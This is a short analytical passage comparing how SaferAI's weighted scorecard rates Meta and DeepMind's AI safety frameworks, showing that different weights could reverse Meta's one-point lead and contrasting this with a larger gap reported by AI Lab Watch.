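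SaferAI's weights for single criteria range from about 0.2% of the total, for a promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings, to 5%, for covering the main known risks. Each of the four broad areas counts for a quarter. DeepMind scores 27% to Meta's 20% on risk treatment, which covers the measures a company takes to reduce risks, but Meta leads in the other three areas and has the higher total. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other areas for 20% each, DeepMind's total would be higher. Meta's overall lead is one percentage point, the same as the difference between its total in the paper's main results (21%) and in the appendix (22%).

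Changing the scale or the weights can therefore reverse a one-point lead, but it is unlikely to turn near-equal scores into the gap of 20% to 5% that AI Lab Watch found. A gap that large almost certainly comes from scoring different evidence. Meta and DeepMind are best treated as tied on the firmness of their written commitments, but comparing how much each company does for safety requires a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks.
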